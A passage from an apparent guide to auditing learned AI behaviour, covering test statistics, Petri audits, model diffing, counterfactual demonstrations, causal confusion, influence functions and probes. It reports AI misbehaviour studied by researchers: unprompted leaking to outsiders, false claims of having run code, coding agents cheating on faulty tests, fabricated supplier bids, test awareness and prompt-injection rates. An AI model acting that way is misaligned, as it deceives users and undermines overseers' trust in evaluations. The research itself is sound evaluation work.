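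Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the seminal discussion, which stressed that seeing no events does not mean the risk is zero. The approximation is slightly cautious for small samples. With no events in 20 trials, it gives an upper limit of 15 percent, while the exact limit in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) is 13.9 percent. An auditor who needs only 90 percent confidence can use 2.3/n, as *SignalCount* (2026) does.

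An auditor can also use the formula to plan the number of trials. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that 299 clean trials are enough to rule out a rate of 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. Ruling out rarer behaviour this way quickly becomes impractical. For example, if an auditor wants to know whether a model misbehaves once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000, a clean result on 520 prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by only 0.77, which is hardly any evidence.

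Improving the tests helps more than adding to them. Kaur considers a test that would bring out the behaviour 90 percent of the time in a model with the tendency and 10 percent of the time in a model without it. If the behaviour doesn't appear in one such test, that is as much evidence against the tendency as about 4,400 clean prompts in the previous example. For the forecourt, the auditor could simulate a long queue at the junction, so that cutting across would save several minutes. A policy that has learned any tendency to take shortcuts is much more likely to show it there.

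As with matched pairs, 400 nearly identical runs may provide little more evidence than one, and daylight runs without violations don't put an upper limit on the violation rate at night.

### Finding rules nobody suspected

A matched pair can test only a rule that somebody has already thought of. To look for others, auditors of language models often use a second model to explore the first. The best-known tool for this is Petri, which the AI company Anthropic released in October 2025. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a plain-language description of a scenario to investigate. An auditor model expands it into a conversation with the target model, playing the user and inventing tools and their results. It can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach. A judge model then scores each transcript for qualities such as deception and flattery, and people read the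 most striking ones.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.8 reports an audit of 2,600 sessions based on about 1,300 scenario descriptions, most of them written by hand. Two different models each ran the full list of scenarios as auditor, and their results generally agreed.

In Petri's first trial, some models that found evidence of wrongdoing while working for a fictional organisation leaked it to outsiders without being told to, which suggested an unstated rule. When Anthropic varied one factor at a time, the models leaked less if their instructions gave them less freedom to act or if the organisation's leaders were not involved. But some tried to leak even when the "wrongdoing" was explicitly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. A model following the rule "expose serious harm" would not leak in that case. Anthropic suggests that the models may have been following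 narrative patterns, and stories about hidden documents usually end in exposure.

Most seeds concern misconduct, but many absorbed norms are harmless or at least undramatic. An auditor looking for norms should also write seeds about ordinary work, such as correcting a superior or answering a complaint. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes a suitable approach, in which an auditor model continues a scenario without pressure, hints or encouragement towards misbehaviour and ends the conversation at a natural stopping point.

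Choosing which transcripts to read can reintroduce the bias. *AuditBench* (2026) generated about 318 Petri transcripts for each model and kept the 50 that a judge rated most concerning and bizarre for an investigator agent to use. This is a sensible way to find dangerous behaviour, but it would leave out any convention that seems normal to the judge. The auditor should also read some transcripts chosen at random.

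Auditors can also study real conversations. OpenAI had AI judges review conversations with its models and found that those in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of its written rules for model behaviour. A user's irritation, like the glare or muttered complaint that driving recordings usually leave out, can be a sign that the model has broken a norm or absorbed a habit that users dislike.

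#### Searching for prompts

Some behaviour appears only in response to unusual prompts. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) searched for prompts that trigger such behaviour in six open models. One method used the model's internals to repeatedly alter prompts and move the model towards a chosen behaviour. The other generated and tested prompts in bulk. They grouped the successful prompts into more than 1,300 patterns and sampled further responses to estimate how often each behaviour occurred, which ranged from 1 percent of responses to nearly all of them. One model replied in Russian to an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat, a behaviour few auditors would have thought to test for.

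This kind of search found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, sometimes claims to have run code that it has not run. Kane and colleagues, who report the finding, saw no sign of the behaviour with their own test prompts. The same search found no prompts that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. The search started from broad categories of misbehaviour, such as misrepresenting the model's own actions, so it can find unexpected triggers and variations but is less likely to find a norm outside those categories.

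Kane and colleagues propose another test for an auditor who suspects a behaviour but doesn't know what triggers it. They fine-tune a small fraction of the model's adjustable weights on blatant examples and see how readily the behaviour appears. A model that already has the behaviour should need less training to show it. They built five models with faults, such as omitting obvious risks, that appeared only when the instructions stated that nobody reviewed the responses. Training 5 percent of the weights distinguished these from five control models in all five cases, which ten standard methods of provoking a model had failed to do.

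Training only 5 percent of Qwen's weights made it falsely claim to have run code 64 percent as often as training all of them did. It produced none of the anger or drug recommendations. Kane and colleagues have not measured how often the method gives false alarms, and it does not reveal the trigger.

#### Comparing two models' outputs

An auditor can also use model diffing, which compares a model before and after training to find whatever changed. Some methods compare the models' internals, but others need only their answers to the same prompts.

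*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, February 2026) compares two methods of the latter kind on 1,000 real user prompts. In the simpler method, a language model reads each pair of answers and lists the differences. A program groups similar differences, and a language model summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A uses more tables". The other method runs both sets of answers through a third model with a sparse autoencoder, picks the features that are active much more often in one set, and turns them into hypotheses.

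To score a hypothesis, a judge reads pairs of answers to 500 new prompts. The hypothesis's frequency is the share of pairs in which the described behaviour appears, and its accuracy is the share of those pairs in which the correct model shows it. Both numbers are necessary because an accurate hypothesis may describe behaviour that rarely appears. When Kempf and colleagues tested a model trained on risky financial advice, the hypothesis that it gave harmful advice had an accuracy of 100 percent but a frequency of only 3.4 percent.

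The simple method and the sparse autoencoder method performed about equally well on accuracy, frequency and how interesting their hypotheses were, but the simple method described behaviour in more general terms. When a new version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite began using more tables, the simple method identified tables, while the sparse autoencoder method identified the characters that draw them. A direct count confirmed that the share of responses containing tables rose from 0.7 to 13.9 percent. Only the simple method detected that answers from the model trained on financial advice had shortened from an average of 496 tokens to 68.

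Both methods missed the case most like an unstated norm. Kempf and colleagues compared a model with a version trained to assume, without mentioning it, that the user was a woman. Few of the 1,000 prompts were likely to bring out this assumption, and the model never stated it. The methods instead detected side effects of the training, such as shorter answers. An auditor should therefore add prompts in which the user's identity, status or mood would plausibly matter.

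The auditor can also set aside some demonstrations before training and compare the learner's answers with the demonstrators' answers to the same prompts. If a hypothesis distinguishes the learner from its starting model but not from its demonstrators, the learner probably picked up that behaviour from them. If it distinguishes the learner from both, the behaviour may be an exaggeration of theirs or a side effect of training. The auditor can then test each surviving hypothesis as a candidate rule, using matched pairs.

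### Ways a test can mislead

Changing the trigger may also change something else. Adding a pedestrian to a driving scene may hide a road sign or leave odd edges in the image, and removing a clause from a chatbot's instructions makes them shorter. The auditor can check whether such side effects explain the result by making a similar change that should not matter, such as adding a litter bin of about the pedestrian's size. If the car stops as often for the bin as for the pedestrian, the test has not shown that the car responds to people. The auditor can also move the pedestrian or use a different figure, since a real effect should persist across these variations.

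Auditors can easily mistake a change in the test for a change in the model's behaviour. When researchers made the scenarios more realistic in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), several models became less likely to take drastic action on their own initiative. The researchers found a likely reason in the transcripts, which was that some models missed the opportunities for misbehaviour now that routine material surrounded them. For each test, an auditor should therefore check that the learner noticed what it was meant to respond to. The auditor can ask a chatbot about it afterwards, or check that a driving policy detects a pedestrian by placing the same pedestrian directly in the road.

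A judge may share the norm under test and so miss it. The driving benchmark NAVSIM v2, for example, waives the penalty for breaking a rule if the human driver in the recording broke the same rule, according to *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). A stop-sign test scored this way would pass a rolling stop wherever the recorded driver also made one. *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels* (2026) reports that the benchmark's creators wanted to avoid penalising manoeuvres that the context justified, but warned that the rule could hide important failures. The same paper describes a system that uses the rule to generate training labels. If the human driver fails a criterion in a scene, every candidate path in that scene passes it, so the human's lapse can influence the policy trained on those labels.

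Language models that act as judges have subtler biases. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that models judging medical answers preferred their own, whether or not they knew who had written them. Removing the scoring instructions did not weaken this preference. But in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged sets of story constraints, which carry no writing style, and their preference for their own work disappeared when they did not know whose it was. Together, these results suggest that judges may respond to a familiar style, which hiding the writer's name would not remove. A judge that apologises as often as the learner may well treat the apologies as ordinary politeness.

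Adding more judge models won't necessarily solve this, because averaging their ratings reduces their individual errors but not the errors they share. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that judge models' ratings of behaviour agreed with the tested models' self-descriptions in a way that human ratings did not.

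To detect the judge's blind spots, the auditor can mix known examples of the suspected behaviour into the transcripts and count how many the judge reports. People from outside the demonstrators' group can also score a sample. It also helps to ask the judge a factual question, such as whether the response contains an apology, rather than whether it is appropriate. Chowdhury and colleagues gave their judge a series of yes-or-no questions and revised them until its verdicts matched human labels. An early version counted advice to put ice on the skin as encouraging self-harm, and their automated search exploited that mistake. Where a program can measure the behaviour directly, as with a car's speed at the line, the auditor may not need a judge.

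Test situations may also differ from those the learner will meet in use. For example, test conversations are often too short. In *Alignment Forecasting*, models trained on data from which a forecaster had removed risky examples behaved better in audits of up to 30 turns, but not in audits of up to 10. The paper's tentative explanation is that short conversations rarely create enough sustained pressure for the difference to show. An auditor can look for such effects by varying the conversation's length, its subject and the user's manner. If the results change, the auditor should report them separately for each condition or weight them by how common each condition is in use.

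A capable language model may recognise that it is being tested. When Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 rate how likely various sessions were to be tests, the model easily distinguished fully simulated sessions from real ones. It had more trouble when the test continued a real coding session on a working computer. Some models mention that they suspect a test, but a model that doesn't mention it may still suspect one.

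In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured how well a model recognises tests by showing it one Petri transcript and one real conversation and asking which was more realistic. If the two were indistinguishable, the Petri transcript would be chosen half the time. It was chosen 10 percent of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2 percent with Opus 4.8. They then had the auditor model draft several versions of each step, improve them using criticism from a copy of the target model, and continue with the most realistic one. The figures rose to 26 and 7 percent. For coding tests, running the target inside the software that programmers use also helped.

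Sonnet 4.6 also behaved differently in more realistic audits. It went along with harmful requests that appeared gradually within routine work, but refused when ordinary audits of the same scenarios presented the harm openly. It may not have refused because it recognised a test, since the realistic audits were also longer and less blunt. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced suspicion of being tested significantly more often than earlier models, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

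The auditor can test whether observation changes the learner's behaviour by giving it matched pairs of instructions, only one of which mentions a review. If an imitation learner behaves differently between the two, that difference may itself be an absorbed norm. Drivers in Feest's Berkeley study stopped fully more often with passengers than alone, and a policy cloned from similar drivers could learn to do the same if it could see the passenger seat. The auditor can test the candidate rule "stop fully when somebody is watching" by putting a passenger in the car.

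## Changing the demonstrations to see what the learner took from them

Suppose the cloned driving policy comes to a full stop at empty junctions more often when it carries a passenger. Matched pairs can establish this, but they can't show where the response came from. The policy may have learned it from the recorded drivers. If the engineers started from a model already trained on text and images, the tendency may predate training on the recordings. The policy may also treat a passenger as one more person near the junction. All three explanations fit the finished policy's behaviour, so further tests of it may not distinguish between them. An auditor who can alter the recordings and retrain the policy can see which alterations make the response disappear. Demonstrations that the auditor adds, removes or alters in one respect for this purpose are called counterfactual demonstrations.

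### Removing, editing and adding demonstrations

The simplest test is to remove the examples that show the suspected rule and retrain the policy. In the invented stop-sign recordings, drivers made 60 full stops at empty junctions. If the policy retrained without these no longer stops at empty junctions, the original policy learned to do so from those recordings. If it still stops occasionally, it may be generalising from busy junctions or drawing on its starting model. The auditor should also train a policy on the full dataset minus 60 randomly chosen recordings, because removing data can change behaviour regardless of what the data contained.

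Removing only some of the relevant examples can be misleading. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned a language model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to about 45 percent of a varied set of test questions, while the starting model very rarely gave any. Removing a random 20 percent of the examples barely changed this rate, and training on a random 5 percent was enough to reproduce it. The data caused the behaviour, but most of the examples were redundant. An auditor who removed a fifth of the examples of a norm and saw no change could therefore wrongly conclude that the norm came from somewhere else.

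Removing demonstrations can also remove too much. If 280 of a dataset's 300 refusals contain an apology, removing them leaves only 20 refusals, and the retrained chatbot may refuse less often as well as apologise less. It is better to delete only the apologies and keep the refusals. Paulo and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which training on insecure code made models broadly misaligned, but not if the data explicitly presented the code as educational. The code was equally insecure in both cases, so the effect must have depended on the apparent reason for writing it.

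Driving recordings are harder to edit, but the auditor can sometimes shuffle one part of them. If a separate camera films the passenger seat, the auditor can swap its footage at random between recordings. The dataset then contains as many passengers as before, but full stops are no longer more common when a passenger is present. If the retrained policy still stops more often with a passenger, it did not learn this from a correlation between passengers and full stops in the recordings.

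An auditor can also record the demonstrators in cases where two candidate rules disagree. Of the 1,000 invented approaches, 997 fit both rule A (stop fully only when another road user is present) and rule B (stop fully only where the view is blocked). The auditor could record 50 more approaches with a waiting pedestrian and a clear view, and 50 with nobody near and a blocked view. Suppose the drivers stop fully 45 times in the first group and 5 times in the second, which supports rule A. In the earlier test, a pedestrian raised the policy's rate of full stops only from 45.5 to 52 percent. If a policy trained on all 1,100 approaches responds strongly to pedestrians, the original policy's weak response came from a gap in the recordings. If the response is still weak, the network may have trouble detecting pedestrians, or 100 new approaches may be too few. The auditor should not tell the drivers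 which feature is being varied. Even then, they may drive more carefully because they know someone is studying them.

Whatever the design, the auditor has to train several policies on each version of the data. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so two policies trained on identical recordings can behave differently. Suppose the auditor trains five policies on the original recordings and five on recordings with the passenger footage shuffled. With a passenger on board, the first five stop fully at 19 to 27 percent of empty junctions and the other five at 9 to 16 percent (again, these figures are invented). If shuffling made no difference, the chance that the second five would have the five lowest rates is 1/252, or about 0.4 percent, because there are 252 ways to choose five policies out of ten. With three policies of each kind, the chance would be 1/20, so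 the evidence would be much weaker. Testing a single policy of each kind at thousands of junctions is no substitute, because it doesn't show how much policies trained on the same data differ.

### Causal confusion

A policy can reproduce its demonstrations almost perfectly by relying on a cue that accompanies the demonstrators' actions without causing them. This problem, called causal confusion, is the main reason a good fit to the demonstrations does not show which rule a policy has learned. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates it with two cloned driving policies. One is given images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other is given the same images with the dashboard covered. Both fit the demonstrations well, but the first learns to brake when the light is on, while the second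 learns to brake for pedestrians.

Because a human does the braking in the recordings, the brake light and the braking always occur together. The same is true in recordings held back to check the policy, so the check does not reveal the mistake. When the policy drives the car, the light comes on only after braking has started, so a policy that brakes only in response to the light never brakes.

The demonstrator's action depends on only some features of a situation. But the previous situation and action influence nearly everything in the present one, so features that play no part in the decision can still predict it. A car's speed is a common example. Suppose a driver waits at a junction for five seconds while a camera takes ten frames a second. The rule "if the car is stationary, stay stationary" predicts the driver's action correctly in 49 of the 50 frames. It is wrong only in the last,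 when the driver moves off, so a policy that follows it never moves off.

De Haan and colleagues tested this in two simple control tasks and three Atari video games. They gave some policies the demonstrator's previous action as an extra input, either as a number or as a small digit in the corner of the game's image. The other policies saw random noise instead of the number, or the image without the digit. Both groups had the same network design and trained on the same demonstrations. The policies that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the policies that saw it predicted unseen demonstrations better but played worse.

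De Haan and colleagues also cite an experiment in a realistic driving simulator that compared a policy that could see the car's past positions with one that could not. The policy with access to past positions predicted human driving better, but it drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. An auditor can make a similar comparison by hiding a feature and retraining the learner. If the retrained learner is worse at predicting recordings but better at driving, the original was probably misusing that feature.

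#### Targeted interventions

De Haan and colleagues first train one network to act on any subset of the features, then search for the subset that contains the true causes. At each training step, they hide a random subset and tell the network which features are hidden. Training a separate policy for each subset would be impractical, because n features have 2ⁿ subsets, or about a billion for the 30 features they used in Pong.

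One way is to ask the demonstrator. The researchers run the policies, collect the situations they reach, and pick out those where policies using different subsets of features disagree most. They ask the demonstrator what to do in these situations and favour the subsets whose policies predict the answers. In the two control tasks, this identified the right features with far fewer questions than DAgger, a standard method that asks about the situations the learner reaches without looking for disagreement. DAgger needed hundreds of questions on one task and tens of thousands on the other to perform as well.

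The other way needs no demonstrator. The researchers run policies based on different subsets and favour the subsets whose policies earn the most reward. This worked better overall, and in the Atari games it was the only way that worked. However, an auditor looking for norms can't rely on it. An Awá arrow presumably flies the same with dark or bright feathers, so the auditor can find out whether the learner should attend to feather colour only from the demonstrators, not from a reward for hunting well.

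Both methods need the situation to be described by numbers that each stand for one feature. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the features of one task together, results got worse. They also acknowledge that they tested their remedy only in fairly simple settings, with a misleading cue they had added themselves.

Later researchers have mostly solved particular cases. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with policies that learn to repeat their previous action. The misleading cue is known in advance, so the method can correct for it without running the policy during training or questioning the demonstrator. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the experimenter's ability to choose the starting situation for each run. It proves that, under certain assumptions, its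 method never hides a feature that influences the demonstrator. For the stop-sign policy, choosing the starting situation would mean placing the car at chosen positions and speeds before recording what a driver does next.

More demonstrations do not always help. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, describe robots that a person can take over from when they make a mistake. A small correction model learns the difference between the person's action and the robot's:

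correction = a(person) − a(robot)

If engineers give the correction model the robot's intended action as an input, as they naturally might, the model can produce the second term by copying that input with the sign reversed. It then has to learn the person's whole action from scratch. Guo and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to cloning the person, however many corrections the model is trained on. They fix this by leaving the robot's action out of the correction model's inputs.

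Guo and colleagues call causal confusion a standing hazard of imitation learning, because no fix for one case has been shown to work for another. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) likewise describes it as an open challenge for driving systems, and *What Matters, When?* (2026) notes that robot policies still respond to irrelevant objects in view. An auditor should therefore expect to find false triggers in a new policy.

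### Changing the examples in a prompt

Retraining is slow, but a language model can also learn from examples in its prompt, which an auditor can change in minutes. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) did this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 submissions from AI coding agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed, so an agent could pass it only by cheating. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to report any task they could not complete.

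In one experiment, agents worked for three rounds in teams of 4 or 16. They could read the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round and see whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected it. Of the agents who saw cheating code that the check had accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of seeing a cheat, because the teams' behaviour determined what each agent saw. A problem that led one agent to cheat might have led its teammates to cheat anyway. In other experiments, Vaid therefore prepared the records in advance. Adding one accepted cheat to the record raised cheating from 44 to 96 percent for gpt-5.6-luna, the model used in most of the experiments, and from 9 to 86 percent for gpt-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, and reported the faulty test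 in all 84 cases.

Vaid also made single changes to records that contained an accepted cheat:

| Change to the record | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the labels | 96% | 88% |
| Remove the sentence explaining that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests | 96% | 81% |
| Add that an audit reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat | 96% | 68% |
| Add that the test is known to be faulty (gpt-4.1) | 86% | 44% |

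An accepted cheat could teach an agent both that cheating is permitted and how to do it. The changes suggest that permission matters, and so does another experiment in which agents saw the sentence about acceptance but no cheat. Of these agents, 44 percent cheated, compared with 6 percent without the sentence. But agents also copied cheats that lacked approval. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34 percent of the agents who saw them still cheated. Even honest examples had an effect, as 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six teammates' honest code fail, compared with none of those who saw an empty record.

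Most agents followed the rule suggested by the record, that passing the visible tests is what counts, rather than the one in their instructions. The effect could also carry over to a new problem. When agents started one with an empty record, 70 percent of those who had earlier seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat, compared with 32 percent of the rest. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent, so most of the effect depended on having the earlier conversation in the prompt.

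Agents copied cheats written by other agents 48 times out of 84, but those written by the experimenters only 11 times out of 84. An auditor who edits demonstrations may therefore underestimate the effect of natural ones.

None of these experiments changed the models' weights. Vaid leaves open whether training on accepted cheats would have a lasting effect. Changing the prompt takes little compute and shows which features of a demonstration a model responds to, but the auditor still has to confirm by retraining that an imitation learner picks up the same features.

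### Training that Anthropic left out

AI companies sometimes change their training data for reasons similar to an auditor's. Part of Claude Opus 4.7's training focused on business skills and robustness against adversarial agents. According to the Claude Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic found that this training had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and left it out when training the newer model.

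The card discusses the change in connection with Vending-Bench 2, an Andon Labs simulation in which a model runs a vending machine business for a year, starting with $500. Andon Labs found no clear instances in Opus 4.8 of the concerning behaviour that earlier models had shown. Anthropic's own tests also found that Opus 4.8 was more honest than Opus 4.7 on most measures, with a tenfold drop in one measure of overconfidence. But it was a worse trader, finishing with $2,992 at the highest effort setting, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. Anthropic attributes this to Opus 4.8 being easier to scam and worse at negotiating. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs reports that Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted.

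Opus 4.8 was also more vulnerable than Opus 4.7 to some prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. When the models operated a computer through its screen, with reasoning on and no extra safeguards, 7.1 percent of single attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 0.5 percent against Opus 4.7. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on the system card, suggests that this was probably another result of leaving out the training. That is plausible, since part of the omitted training concerned adversarial agents. But attacks through a web browser succeeded less often against Opus 4.8, in 31.5 percent of attempts compared with 40 percent for Opus 4.7. That comparison is uneven because the attackers had developed their browser attacks against Opus 4.7.

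Anthropic may have good internal evidence for its finding, but it does not describe that evidence in the passage, and comparing the two releases provides little. Opus 4.8 did better in nearly all of Anthropic's capability tests, so the missing component is very unlikely to have been the only change. Opus 4.8 was also better at recognising tests. The UK AI Security Institute found that it could tell real tasks from synthetic copies 79 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for Opus 4.7. If a model behaves more honestly when it suspects a test, this difference could explain some of the apparent improvement.

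The size of the effect on business skill is uncertain too. The two models' balances differed by about $7,900 at the highest effort setting, but by only $2,200 at a lower one. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the benchmark's headline scores average five runs per model. In one run, Opus 4.8 spent over $9,000 on a "membership", and one loss of that size would lower a five-run average by about $1,800.

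Later models' behaviour is consistent with the idea that training for business success encourages dishonesty, but it doesn't establish it, because the models also differ from one another in many other ways. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 moved back towards the earlier models' behaviour. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 reached a record average balance of $11,182 in a competitive version of the simulation while fabricating bids from suppliers.

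A proper test would start from one partly trained model and continue its training in four ways: with both kinds of data, with only the business-skills data, with only the adversarial-robustness data, and with neither. All else would stay the same, and each version would need several runs. This would also show whether one kind of data caused the dishonesty while the other protected the model from scams. The test would probably be too expensive at the scale of Opus 4.8, so a developer might have to use a smaller model and accept that the results may not carry over.

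### Estimating influence without retraining

Retraining a model once for every example in a dataset is rarely feasible. Influence functions estimate the result instead. They start from the finished model and calculate how giving an example slightly more weight in training would have changed a chosen behaviour. *TUCO* (2026), which applies them to robot demonstrations, gives the formula

influence of z = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ)

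where θ stands for the model's weights, f measures the behaviour and ℓ is the training loss on example z. The symbol ∇ means the rate of change as the weights change. H describes how the slope of the average loss changes with the weights, so H⁻¹ converts the extra push from an example into a change in the weights. The term ∇f then converts that change into a change in behaviour.

Take a policy for empty junctions that has a single weight θ and stops fully with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Trained on 60 full stops in 600 approaches, it has p = 0.1. The probability changes with θ at a rate of p(1 − p) = 0.09, and H is also 0.09. For a recorded full stop, the loss changes at a rate of p − 1 = −0.9. The influence of that recording on the probability of stopping is therefore

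−0.09 × (1/0.09) × (−0.9) = 0.9

Removing the recording lowers its weight by 1/600, so the predicted change in p is −0.9/600 = −0.0015. Retraining would give p = 59/599, or about 0.0985, almost exactly what the formula predicts. The formula is less accurate for large changes. If the auditor removed all 60 full stops, the formula would predict p = 0.01, whereas retraining would give 0.

In a large network, H is too big to calculate exactly, so researchers approximate it or leave it out and compare only the directions in which two examples push the weights. Robots raise another difficulty because engineers train a policy to match recorded actions but care about what happens when it runs, as *CUPID* (2025) points out. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) therefore estimates each demonstration's influence on the policy's expected reward. An auditor could replace that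 reward with the frequency of a suspected habit, such as stopping fully for passengers.

Paulo and colleagues checked their influence estimates by retraining, with 12 runs for each version of the data. Removing the 20 percent of examples with the highest estimated influence lowered the rate of harmful answers from 45 to 40 percent, while removing the 20 percent with the lowest raised it to almost 55 percent. Removing examples at random had almost no effect, so the estimates contained real information. They also reflected something that reading the examples could miss, since removing the fifth chosen by a classifier that scored each example's harmfulness made little difference.

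After the researchers removed the most influential fifth of the examples, the model still gave harmful answers 40 percent of the time. This gives little support to the idea that a few bad examples are usually to blame. The influence estimates also worked best for the model that had produced them, so an auditor should not assume that a list of influential examples for one learner applies to another.

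Methods of estimating influence can also disagree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. An auditor can guard against this by choosing the method in advance and confirming its main findings by retraining, as Paulo and colleagues did.

### Limited-parameter fine-tuning

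Another inexpensive approach is to add demonstrations and see how readily the learner picks them up. This is how Kane and colleagues test for a behaviour whose trigger is unknown, a method they call limited-parameter fine-tuning. They train a randomly chosen fraction of the model's adjustable weights on a few hundred blatant examples, usually for 100 steps, and a judge regularly scores the model's answers to new prompts. They repeat this with different fractions and with all of the adjustable weights, and calculate

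recovered score = score after training the fraction / score after training all

A score near 1 means that the small update brought out the behaviour as strongly as full training did. The fraction of weights updated matters a great deal, because no model learns anything if it is too small and every model learns the behaviour if it is too large.

The recovered score means little by itself because some behaviours are easier to learn than others, so Kane and colleagues use two kinds of control. One is a similar model that is not thought to have the behaviour, trained on the same examples. The other is the same model trained on examples of behaviours that it is not thought to have. They used the second kind for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. At 5 percent of the weights, its recovered score was 0.64 for false claims about running code and 0.00 for both control behaviours, angry outbursts and recommending hard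 drugs.

They also used both kinds of control on Gemma 3 27B, a model that can express apparent distress in long conversations. Updating only 5 percent of its weights taught it to express distress about as fully as updating all of them, but it needed at least 25 percent to learn to answer in Greek or to mention birds in nearly every sentence. Two other models, which do not normally express distress, did not learn it as fully from small updates. Comparing models helps check whether distress is simply easier for any model to learn than Greek.

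The design best suited to an imitation learner compares it with its own starting model. Kane and colleagues tried this with seven models that other researchers had fine-tuned from Qwen3-14B to have hidden behaviours. They trained the models on examples that did not have to match the hidden behaviour exactly. For a model that was sceptical of AI legislation, they used responses that dismissed internal safety checks. All seven models picked up the related behaviour more readily than the starting model did, especially when Kane's team trained 10 to 20 percent of the adjustable weights. However, the team had chosen models that already showed their hidden behaviour clearly, which made the test fairly easy.

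An auditor could apply the same comparison to a chatbot suspected of learning to flatter senior colleagues. If the chatbot learns blatant flattery from a smaller update than its model needed before fine-tuning, the fine-tuning probably strengthened the tendency. Identifying the demonstrations responsible would still require influence estimates or retraining. Kane and colleagues caution that they did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit, so it is not yet clear how much it would add to ordinary testing.

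## Examining the learner's internal representations and self-reports

In the invented matched-pair test, a waiting pedestrian had only a small effect on the cloned driving policy. Its network may barely detect pedestrians, or it may detect them well but hardly use the information. The engineers would need a better detector in the first case and better demonstrations in the second. The auditor can put a pedestrian directly in the road to see whether the car reacts, but that doesn't show whether the network detects one waiting on the pavement. The policy's internal activations may show whether it does.

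Activations may also help to distinguish a convention from a lack of skill. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot gripper that closes just short of a bowl. An observer can't tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or decided to close too early. Similarly, when a car rolls over a stop line, an observer can't tell whether it learned to do so from its demonstrators or failed to stop in time.

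### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that someone trains on a network's activations to detect a particular feature of the situation. For activations h, the usual probe gives the feature a probability of

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

where training chooses the weights w and the constant b. To test whether the driving policy represents waiting pedestrians, the auditor records its activations in situations with and without one, trains the probe on some junctions and tests it on others. The original recordings are unsuitable for this, because pedestrians and blocked views nearly always occurred together, and the probe might learn to detect parked vans. The matched pairs are better because the pedestrian is the only difference within each pair.

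Suppose the probe is right 97 percent of the time at new junctions, and a second probe detects blocked views equally well. The policy then represents both triggers, but the auditor still doesn't know which one makes it stop. Both are visible in the camera image, so a network that passes on most of its input will carry information about both, whether or not it uses that information.

Comparing the probe with one trained on the raw input shows whether the network has made the information easier to extract. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) made this comparison for driving policies trained by behaviour cloning and by reinforcement learning. The internal representations predicted the behaviour of surrounding vehicles better than the raw inputs did, but mostly for simple behaviour. Information that a network has made easier to extract may still have little influence on its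 actions.

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. In many robot datasets, each scene always comes with the same task, so a policy can copy the demonstrators without using the instruction. The researchers kept the scene fixed and changed the instruction to name another object within reach. In simulation, four policies still went for the original object in 86.5 to 98.3 percent of trials, and for the newly named one in 0.5 to 13 percent. Two of the policies did much the same on real robots. In one example, the instruction changed from tomato sauce to barbecue sauce, and the robot picked up the tomato sauce both times.

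Probes on these two policies nevertheless identified the newly named object almost perfectly. An auditor who relied on them would have concluded that the robots were following the instruction. But the probes used activations from the positions of the instruction's words, where the object's name enters the network, so their success is not very surprising. A probe closer to the network's output would be a harder test, but it still wouldn't show that the information affects the action.

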